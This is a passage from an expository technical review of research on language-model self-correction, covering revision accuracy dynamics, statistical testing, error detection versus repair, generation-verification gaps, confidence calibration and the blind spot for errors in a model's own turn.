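This is good evidence that corruption caused the loss, since removing it removed the loss. It also shows that GPT-4o mini repaired few answers, because the gain without corruption equals $(1-a)c$, which was only 0.2 points here. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent harm, but real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

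They also report that a corruption rate of about 0.5% cleanly separated the models that revision helped or left unchanged from those it harmed. That boundary is not a general rule, because the highest corruption rate at which revision still helps depends on the model's accuracy and correction rate. In Zhang's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K despite a corruption rate of 4.2%.

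### What happens over many rounds

If both rates stay the same from round to round, the accounting identity also predicts where repeated revision will end. Writing $a_t$ for accuracy after $t$ rounds,

$$a_{t+1} = c + (1-c-k)\,a_t.$$

Accuracy stops changing when each round spoils as many answers as it repairs, so that $(1-a)c = ak$. Solving for $a$ gives the limit

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by $1-c-k$. After $t$ rounds,

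$$a_t = a^* - (1-c-k)^t\,(a^* - a_0).$$

When $c+k$ is below 1, accuracy moves steadily towards the limit $a^*$, and the steps shrink by the same factor each time. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. The break-even condition is equivalent to $a < a^*$, so a loop improves accuracy only while accuracy is below the limit.

With Mistral Large's rates on satisfiability, the limit is 88.9% and the factor is 0.44. Accuracy would rise from 34.6% to 65.0%, 78.4% and 84.3% over three rounds. Only the first round was measured, because Stav and colleagues revised each answer once. Claude Haiku 4.5's limit on the multiple-choice puzzles is 34.1%, just below its initial accuracy of 35.0%, so more rounds at the same rates would barely change its accuracy.

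Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and compared its predictions with accuracy over five rounds of revision. They used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. In each test they measured the two rates in the first round and plotted the predicted curve alongside the actual accuracies. The two match closely in the plots, but the paper reports no numerical measure of the error. The first-round prediction is correct by construction because the rates come from that round, so only the later rounds test the theory.

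In a more demanding test, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sets of answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right and had it revise them repeatedly. Every set ended at the same accuracy. Repeated revision can therefore make an entirely correct set of answers as inaccurate as a set that started out entirely wrong and was revised in the same way.

With oracle stopping, $k$ is zero, so the limit is 100% for any correction rate above zero. But when Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point. They suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest limit, although this search needs an answer key.

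### When the rates do not stay constant

Yang and colleagues directly verified that the rates stayed nearly constant for only one model, Llama 3 8B. A general reason to expect drift is that questions differ in difficulty and the easy repairs happen first.

Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong answers and never spoils a right one. Each round of revision has an 80% chance of repairing each of 50 answers, and no chance of repairing the other 50. The first round repairs 40 answers, a correction rate of 40%. The second round starts with 60 wrong answers, but only 10 are repairable, so it repairs 8 and the correction rate drops to 13%. A forecast that assumed the rate would stay at 40% would predict that all 100 answers are eventually repaired, but at most 50 can be.

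Yang and colleagues' theory allows for this, since each question can have its own two rates. They assume constant rates when they average over a dataset. Their test with different starting accuracies cannot show whether that assumption holds, because questions with different rates would also settle at the same average wherever they started.

The theory also assumes that the next answer depends only on the current one. In the experiments, the model was given only its latest answer, but Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt, and a model may well respond differently to its third critique than to its first. Temperature 0 causes another problem, because a model that returns its previous response word for word gets the same input in the next round and must repeat that answer in every later round.

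### Whether the rates predict new results

Anyone deciding whether to use revision needs to know whether rates measured on old questions will hold for new ones. Reitich generated three sets of arithmetic problems, each split equally among five levels of complexity, and used rates from two sets to predict results on the third. A model solved each problem again after reading a worked solution. The solution usually came from another model, and so was external feedback, but in one comparison it came from the same model.

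Predictions for each level of complexity were off by 0.9 to 1.5 points on average when one model played both roles, and by 2.7 to 5.1 points when two models did. The errors were larger when the mix of problems changed. For one pair of models, using the same two rates for every level predicted overall accuracy to within 0.8 points on the original mix, but the average error rose to 7.1 points when Reitich limited the test set to one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

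Real questions aren't labelled by difficulty, so Reitich tested whether simple features could stand in for the labels. In the test, a second model chose between two candidate answers to GSM8K questions. None of the six features, such as the question's length or how many numbers it contained, did well at separating the cases where this helped from those where it hurt. A rate measured on one set of questions is therefore a reasonable forecast for similar questions, but a poor one for a different mix.

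Small changes to the input can also affect the rates. Llama 3.2 wrote 960 programs, of which 357 passed their tests. When it revised those 357, it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model. The 28 broken programs do not show that revision was harmful overall, because repairing 28 of the 603 programs that failed would have offset them, and the experiment did not measure repairs.

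### Revising only some answers

The break-even condition applies only to the answers that are revised, so a strong model that discriminates well between its right and wrong answers can benefit from revising only the doubtful ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and marks 20 answers as doubtful, including 8 of its 10 wrong ones. The marked answers contain 12 right and 8 wrong, so the required ratio falls from 9 to 1.5.

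Zhang tried to make this choice with small statistical models, called gates, that used the language model's confidence and other features of the first answer to decide whether to revise it. The results vary widely:

| Model and task | First answers (%) | Revise everything | Revise when the gate advises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
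| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | – | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

On BoolQ, the gate turned a loss into a gain. For Llama, it did almost no better than revising every answer, and for Qwen3-Coder it missed a gain of nearly 28 points. The gates learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so they depend on external feedback even though the revision does not. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on questions it had not been tuned on.

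### Testing a loop with paired outcomes

A test of a self-critique loop should record whether each answer was right before and after revision, because very different behaviour can produce similar changes in accuracy. In Zhang's experiment, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision because the program kept the original answer unless the model's output clearly indicated a change. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, so its number of right answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216.

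McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues used, checks whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If revision has no overall effect, each remaining answer is as likely to be a repair as a spoiled answer, like the toss of a fair coin. With $r$ repaired and $s$ spoiled answers, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(r-s)^2}{r+s},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

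- Mistral Large on satisfiability: $(76-5)^2/81 = 62.2$, a clear gain.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice puzzles: $(51-53)^2/104 = 0.04$, no evidence of any change.
- Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ: $(122-159)^2/281 = 4.9$, a small but significant loss.
- Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K: $(27-31)^2/58 = 0.3$, no evidence of any change.

With fewer than about 25 changed answers, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

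Published accuracies are often not enough to run the test. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after revision. Reitich points out that revision could have repaired from 0 to 9 of the nine wrong answers and spoiled from 8 to 17 of the right ones. If it repaired none and spoiled 8, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 0.008, but if it repaired 9 and spoiled 17, the statistic is only 2.5, which is not significant.

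Detecting a small gain requires a large test set. If revision repairs 3% of all answers and spoils 2%, accuracy rises by one point, but McNemar's statistic does not reach 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, until the test has 1,920 questions. With 200 questions, the same rates would give six repaired answers and four spoiled ones, a difference that could easily be luck.

Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong in both passes, so the comparison covers the same questions. But about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts hit the limit on reasoning length, so some of its repairs and losses may reflect where the text was cut off.

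### Comparing revision with the same budget for sampling

Even a significant gain has to be compared with a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute. Bilal and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, revised each one over four rounds and took the most common final answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 competition problems, this gave 58.0% accuracy, compared with 29.4% for a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions.

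The main comparison gives both methods eight solutions, but not equal computation. Each round of revision takes three calls to the model, one to continue or rewrite the solution, one to critique it and one to correct it. Including the first attempt, revision uses 13 calls per solution and 104 per problem, while the vote uses eight per problem. Bilal and colleagues report the computation used separately. They also argue that more samples would add little, because the number of distinct lines of reasoning on one set of competition problems rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. That may be right, but the direct test is a vote over as many solutions as the model can generate with the computation used for revision.

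Bilal and colleagues also removed the critique to see how much it contributed, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%. Nearly all of the improvement over the vote therefore came from rewriting the solutions, and 2.4 points came from having the model criticise them first.

### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, chosen on separate questions with known answers. If the rates stay constant, each round's gain is the previous gain multiplied by $1-c-k$. For Mistral Large on satisfiability, the forecast gains are 30.3, 13.4, 5.9 and 2.6 points, and someone paying per round can stop when the next gain isn't worth the price. If the first round shows a loss, the number of rounds should be zero.

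A loop can also decide separately for each answer when to stop revising and which version to keep, provided it does not consult the answer key. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) had GPT-4 estimate how likely each answer was to contain an error, using the agreement among five fresh solutions, its stated confidence and a check of each reasoning step. Their loop stops when this estimate barely changes, returns to the previous version if the estimate clearly rises, and keeps the version with the lowest estimate if the answer switches back to an earlier one. On their 440 reasoning tasks, accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four.

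Such a rule depends on an accurate score. If a model is confident in a wrong revision, the score improves and the loop keeps the mistake. Wu and colleagues' "overshoot rate" counts cases in which the model's own error score rose, so it does not measure how many right answers the loop spoiled. Liu and Meng found that a stopping method based on confidence halted harmful revisions, but that asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

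## Is the weak step finding the error or repairing it?

Both steps are weak. Early experiments suggested that the problem was almost entirely in finding errors, but in later ones models often failed to fix an error even after detailed feedback about it. Failing at either step leaves wrong answers wrong, but poor detection also leads models to revise right answers, which can make them wrong.

Revision has three parts. The model has to notice that an answer is wrong (detection), find the faulty step (location) and write something better (repair). If a loop revises only the answers it flags, the correction rate $c$ and the corruption rate $k$ each split into two factors:

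$$c = d\,r, \qquad k = f\,s.$$

Let $d$ be the share of wrong answers that the model flags, and $r$ the share of those flagged answers that revision corrects. Let $f$ be the share of right answers that the model flags by mistake, and $s$ the share of those flagged answers that revision spoils. Suppose a model flags 80% of its wrong answers and corrects 30% of the ones it flags, and also flags 25% of its right answers and spoils 20% of those. Its correction rate $c = dr$ is then 24% and its corruption rate $k = fs$ is 5%, so repeated revision at these rates would settle at about 83% accuracy. Better detection raises $c$ and lowers $k$, while locating the error within an answer more accurately mainly raises $r$.

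### Repair when the location is known

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and matching brackets, and had the first mistake in each one marked. For four of the five kinds, people without special training marked the mistakes, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

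Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, correctly named the first faulty step, or reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, scored 24.7% at best. Asking about each step separately found more mistakes but also produced more false alarms, as expected, because each extra question is another chance to wrongly reject a step. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps will reject 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

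To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told the program where the first mistake was. PaLM 2 kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the faulty step and continued from there. They compared this with restarting from a randomly chosen step:

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location (%) | Random location | Right answers spoiled, true location (%) | Random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
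| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Knowing where the error was roughly doubled the number of repairs on most tasks and more than tripled it on bracket matching. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But on every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, so the phrase "can correct them" in the paper's full title is somewhat overstated.

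A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so trying to repair the mistake spoiled some right answers. The percentages for right answers come from only a few dozen cases per task, but they matter for accurate models. At the rates for tracking swapped objects, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would fall to 92.8%. Repair would lower accuracy for any model that starts above about 87%, even though the location of every mistake is known.

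### Repair without detection

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li measured the three parts separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model judged whether its wrong solutions were correct, tried to fix them, and then tried again with its own guess at the faulty step as a hint.

| Model | First answers right (%) | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
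|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it noticed. It could do this because the repair prompt told it to check each step and correct any errors, whatever its earlier verdict. The model could therefore solve the problem again and reach the right answer without identifying the original mistake. The formula $c = dr$ doesn't describe loops that revise every answer in this way.

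GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

Li's main finding is an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model, DeepSeek, repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that strong models' remaining errors are hard to repair because they are mostly misreadings and faulty logic rather than calculation mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5's share with three more repairs. The models also classified their own errors, and the shares reported for DeepSeek's error types (44%, 33% and 22%) cannot come from 30 errors, though they match 4, 3 and 2 out of 9.

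DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight with hints, although the abstract also states that hints hurt every model. The hints clearly hurt the other two models. Each hint came from the model itself, so a wrong guess at the error's location may have directed attention away from the real mistake.

### Good feedback that does not lead to repair

If finding errors were the only problem, a model given excellent feedback should fix nearly all of its mistakes. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with the full solution where one existed, and explained the error. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times.

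Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the accuracy of a model that made full use of the feedback. Even the best models stopped 15 to 25 points short of that target on the 2024 AIME competition problems and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA's science questions.

The feedback was useful. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the competition problems with detailed explanations, compared with 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong. To find out why some problems remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify Claude 3.7's failures on four of the nine tasks. In 63% to 100% of these failures, the feedback was clear and accurate, but the model did not use it. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

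The problem is clearest on multiple-choice questions, where a model that crossed out each rejected option would eventually reach the right answer. The models often kept returning to the same one or two options instead. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but improved accuracy little. Discarding answers that had already failed helped more, though accuracy still fell short of the target. The cause of this resistance to correction is unknown. Jiang and colleagues found no link between it and the model's initial confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions.

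*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) reports a related test on eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After a wrong answer, the model saw the correct one and wrote a hint meant to help without giving it away. The model then retried the question with the hint but not the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. Telling the model only that it had been wrong raised accuracy by 2.45 points, so the hints may have contributed about two points. The comparison is rough because the retry without hints was run on only 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset.

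Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot explain its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to explain it without the answer. That is reasonable, but revision doesn't always require an explanation. The final prompt did not include the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment tested whether a model could write a useful hint for a new attempt. A small model might fail at that and still notice a wrong sum when rereading its work. Many of the hints were also poor. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains and often contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

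### Making errors easier to locate

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made errors easier to locate by having models write one complete step at a time. When a model judged its answer wrong, it named the first faulty step. The program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from that point. They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six reasoning benchmarks.

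On solutions known to be wrong, the models restarted from a point before the first error 36% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. When they had to quote the error from the same solutions shown as continuous text, the range was 17% to 67%. A restart from before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one that kept the error. A model could always avoid the error by restarting from step one, but the larger models usually chose a step at or close to the first error. The reference error locations came from three Claude models rather than from people, and all three agreed on 68% of the solutions.

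When the models also had to identify the wrong answers themselves, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and 25.1% of right ones. Revision corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. By the break-even condition, revision at those rates would improve accuracy only if a model's initial accuracy were below 73%.

Samanta and colleagues' figures suggest that repair is at least as weak as self-verification, which they call the remaining bottleneck. If models flagged about three-quarters of the wrong answers and corrected 10.8% of all wrong answers, they repaired only about one in seven of those they flagged. This ratio is approximate because the detection figures combine several rounds. False alarms also became more common in later rounds, probably partly because right answers that a model recognises leave the loop early, while those it misjudges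 stay in.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Self-correction would be much more promising if models could check answers better than they produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of task in which this can happen:

- **Computation.** A large sudoku, like the Game of 24, is easier to check than to solve.
- **Facts.** Recognising a name is often easier than recalling it. For a language model, checking is a choice between yes and no, while answering means producing the right sequence of tokens.
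- **Taste.** A reader can recognise excellent prose without being able to write it, and models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own.

Checking an answer is no easier than producing one when both require the same knowledge or reasoning. A model that has never encountered a fact, for example, has nothing to compare an answer with.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage by how much a model's answers improve when its own scores filter them. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $u(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's average accuracy is

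$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[u(x,y)].$$

A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$, which a function $w$ turns into a weight. With a simple filter, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Reweighting gives a new distribution,

$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\,w(\hat{u}_g(x,y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

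$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. When it checks these answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 48 right and 16 wrong answers, so 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 15 points over the original 60%. If it accepted 80% of the wrong answers too, 48 right and 32 wrong ones would remain, so accuracy would still be 60% and the gap would be zero.

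In general, a checker that accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $v$ of wrong ones multiplies the odds of being right by $t/v$:

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{t}{v}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Filtering therefore helps whenever $t$ is greater than $v$, however accurate the model already is. Revision has a stricter condition because it can turn right answers into wrong ones, while a filter only discards answers. But a filter needs a mix of right and wrong answers to choose from, so it can't help if all 100 answers to a question are wrong.

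### How large the gap is

Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers to each question and then judge them. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so that this training would not confound the results. The judging methods included a correct-or-incorrect label, a score from one to ten with reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers.

On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of the methods, even though they solved some of the problems. One exception was Qwen2 0.5B, which gained 3.4 points with the correct-or-incorrect label in a comparison that used the best acceptance thresholds. Larger models usually gained a little. Qwen2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with any one of three judging methods and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

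The absolute gap did not grow steadily with model size, partly because a model with 99% accuracy can gain only one more point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the worked example, this is 15 points out of 40, or 37.5%. With the more stable judging methods, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining.

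How easy a task looks to check did not reliably predict how much models gained from filtering their own answers. On 4-by-4 sudokus, filtering raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not help the 7B model. A grid is simple to check in principle, but a model still has to do the check correctly. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point at every model size.

Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained models on their own accepted answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. This would not happen if the checker's acceptance rates stayed fixed. In the worked example $t/v$ is 2, so each round would double the odds, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92%. But the errors that survive a filter are the ones the checker accepts, so $t/v$ moves towards 1. The answers also became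 less varied, which Song and colleagues think happened because the models converged on the same wrong answer to some questions.

### Checking facts

The trivia result seems to conflict with the work of Davidson and colleagues, who found that models were clearly better at checking facts than producing them. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated material weakened their ability to verify less than their ability to produce. When new training replaced an old fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true.

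OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it could judge its own answers equally well, discarding the ones it rejected would leave a set that was 87% correct.

That is unlikely, because the incorrect scores did not come from the model. A model's own wrong answers are usually ones it finds plausible, and plausible errors are harder to reject. In Davidson and colleagues' test on the weekly US music chart, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference between other people's errors and the model's own probably explains much of the conflict with the trivia result, although Song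 and colleagues also used older and less capable models.

### Confidence as an error detector

A model's confidence could be used to decide which answers to revise, with little extra compute. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging early results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and self-evaluation improved when a model could see several of its own answers before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

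Later evidence on discrimination, the ability a self-critique loop needs most, is mixed. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed studies of factual questions and found that most discrimination scores were between 0.70 and 0.85. Those scores are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a model in that range would still flag many right answers as wrong. They also simulated a model with a score of 0.71. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its right answers. A loop that revised those answers instead would put about half of its right answers at risk. The share of right answers withheld fell below 5% only when the discrimination score reached 0.95.

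Results were much worse in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), which covers 17,420 self-evaluations by 13 models. Average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the evaluation was right than when it was wrong, and it was lower in 40% of the combinations of model and dataset. More accurate models aren't necessarily better at detecting their own errors. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), the least accurate model had the most informative confidence.

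Working through a problem can make a model's confidence a better predictor of whether its answer is right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on maths questions predicted success no better than chance (0.50) before it attempted them, but scored 0.79 afterwards. Reasoning models' behaviour also gives some sign of when they are wrong. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), they were more likely to abstain after a wrong answer than after a right one in all sixteen comparisons, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

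These scores can exaggerate how useful confidence is for choosing between two versions of an answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions, each answered ten times. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a confidence of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a confidence of 0. Discrimination is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because confidence shows only which question is easier.

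Real models show a milder version of this pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on competition maths and science questions, using four measures of certainty based on token probabilities. Every measure was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at picking out the right answers to a given question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the measures picked out right answers at close to chance. A self-critique loop has to choose which questions to revisit and then decide whether the new answer is better than the old one, and token-level certainty is more useful for the first decision than for the second.

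## Why do models miss errors in their own text that they catch elsewhere?

Language models often correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake in their own reply, even though they clearly have the knowledge to correct it. Experiments that varied only who appeared to have made the error suggest two main causes: the examples used to train chat models and the text's position in the conversation. Moving an answer into a new conversation can remove much of the leniency, but it doesn't help with errors that the model would miss anywhere.

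A chat model receives text in which markers show the role of whoever or whatever supplied each part of the conversation. The usual roles are the user, the model itself, tools such as a calculator, and the system, which carries the developer's instructions. The model has no separate memory of what it wrote, so researchers can insert a sentence it never wrote into its turn.

### The self-correction blind spot

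*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length responded to the same error in their own turn and in a user's message. One question was "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", followed by "The answer is 3." In the printed example, when the false answer was in the model's own turn, the model could have continued from there but ended its turn without comment. When the false answer was part of the user's message, the model replied in a new turn and corrected it to 2.

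The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 maths solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. The table shows how often the 14 models went on to reach the right answer. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Type of error | In the model's turn (%) | In the user's message | In the model's turn, then "Wait" |
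|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| Inserted errors in grade-school maths | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Genuine errors in maths | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

A value of 0% means the model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average was 64.5%, so the models recovered from their "own" errors only about a third as often as in the other case. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models, also had blind spots, of 52.5% and 41.4% respectively.

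This tests spontaneous correction, since nobody asked the models to check anything. Besides the apparent author, the two versions differ in where the text appears in the conversation. A finished answer in the model's turn is a natural place to stop, while a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of role from that of position. In a self-critique loop, the model is asked to check its work, so the blind spot could be smaller.

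Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which shows that the models could often fix the errors once prompted to continue. But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the results don't show how often adding "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

The size of the blind spot also depends on the use of planted errors. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message so that they appeared to be someone else's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

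### The training-data explanation

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples chat models learn from. People who write example answers usually submit a polished version without false starts. Tsui counted words and phrases such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several training collections. In five collections of ordinary chat examples, the median example contained none. In two large collections of reasoning traces, which record a model working through a problem, the medians were 30 and 170.

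To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. When errors in grade-school maths were inserted into the model's own turn, its accuracy rose from 1.9% before training to 36.3% after. More than 98% of the traces were not about maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic.

A small part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, which also narrows the gap. Its accuracy on those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If it had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot on these problems would have been 44% instead of 35%, still far below the original 97%.

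### The same claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks on which it failed to correct the claim, then told it to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result.

In the comparison conditions, the model also received an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a calculator's response or a block of stored memory in a system message. The original stayed in the model's reasoning, which Chen and colleagues call its thought. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items each. The table covers seven of these combinations and shows how often the models named the claim and rejected it.

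| Model and task | Own thought only (%) | Copy in a user message | Copy in a tool response | Copy in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67 | 73 | 67 | 90 |
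| GPT-OSS-20B, maths | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

At least one of the labels produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations. With the most effective label, the increases in those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations already had rates of 67% and 77% without a copy, so they had less room to improve. After correction for the number of comparisons, the increase remained significant in nine combinations.

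A second copy of the claim might help simply by drawing attention to the error. To test this, Chen and colleagues placed the copy inside Qwen2.5 72B's own thought, which raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%. Setting the copy off with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate to between 33% and 40%, and placing it in the memory block raised the rate to 70%.

The role mattered, but much of the effect came from the label's meaning. Replacing the word "memory" with a nonsense word while keeping the system role gave a rate of only 30%, no better than with brackets. A general warning that the model's earlier thoughts might contain errors also worked poorly, lowering the rate to 3.3%.

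These rates measure whether a model names the error, not whether it gets the answer right. The models often recalculated the result correctly without mentioning the false claim. Qwen2.5 72B gave the right final answer in 76.7% of cases with no copy and 80.0% with the memory block. For Llama 3.3 70B on maths, the memory block raised the naming rate from 0% to 87%, while final accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. No change in final accuracy was statistically significant, but 30 items are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

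Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat their own reasoning as something to dispute. They call this ability addressability. The ability matters when a person or program relies on the model to report its mistakes, but it matters less when only the final answer counts.

### Self-attribution bias

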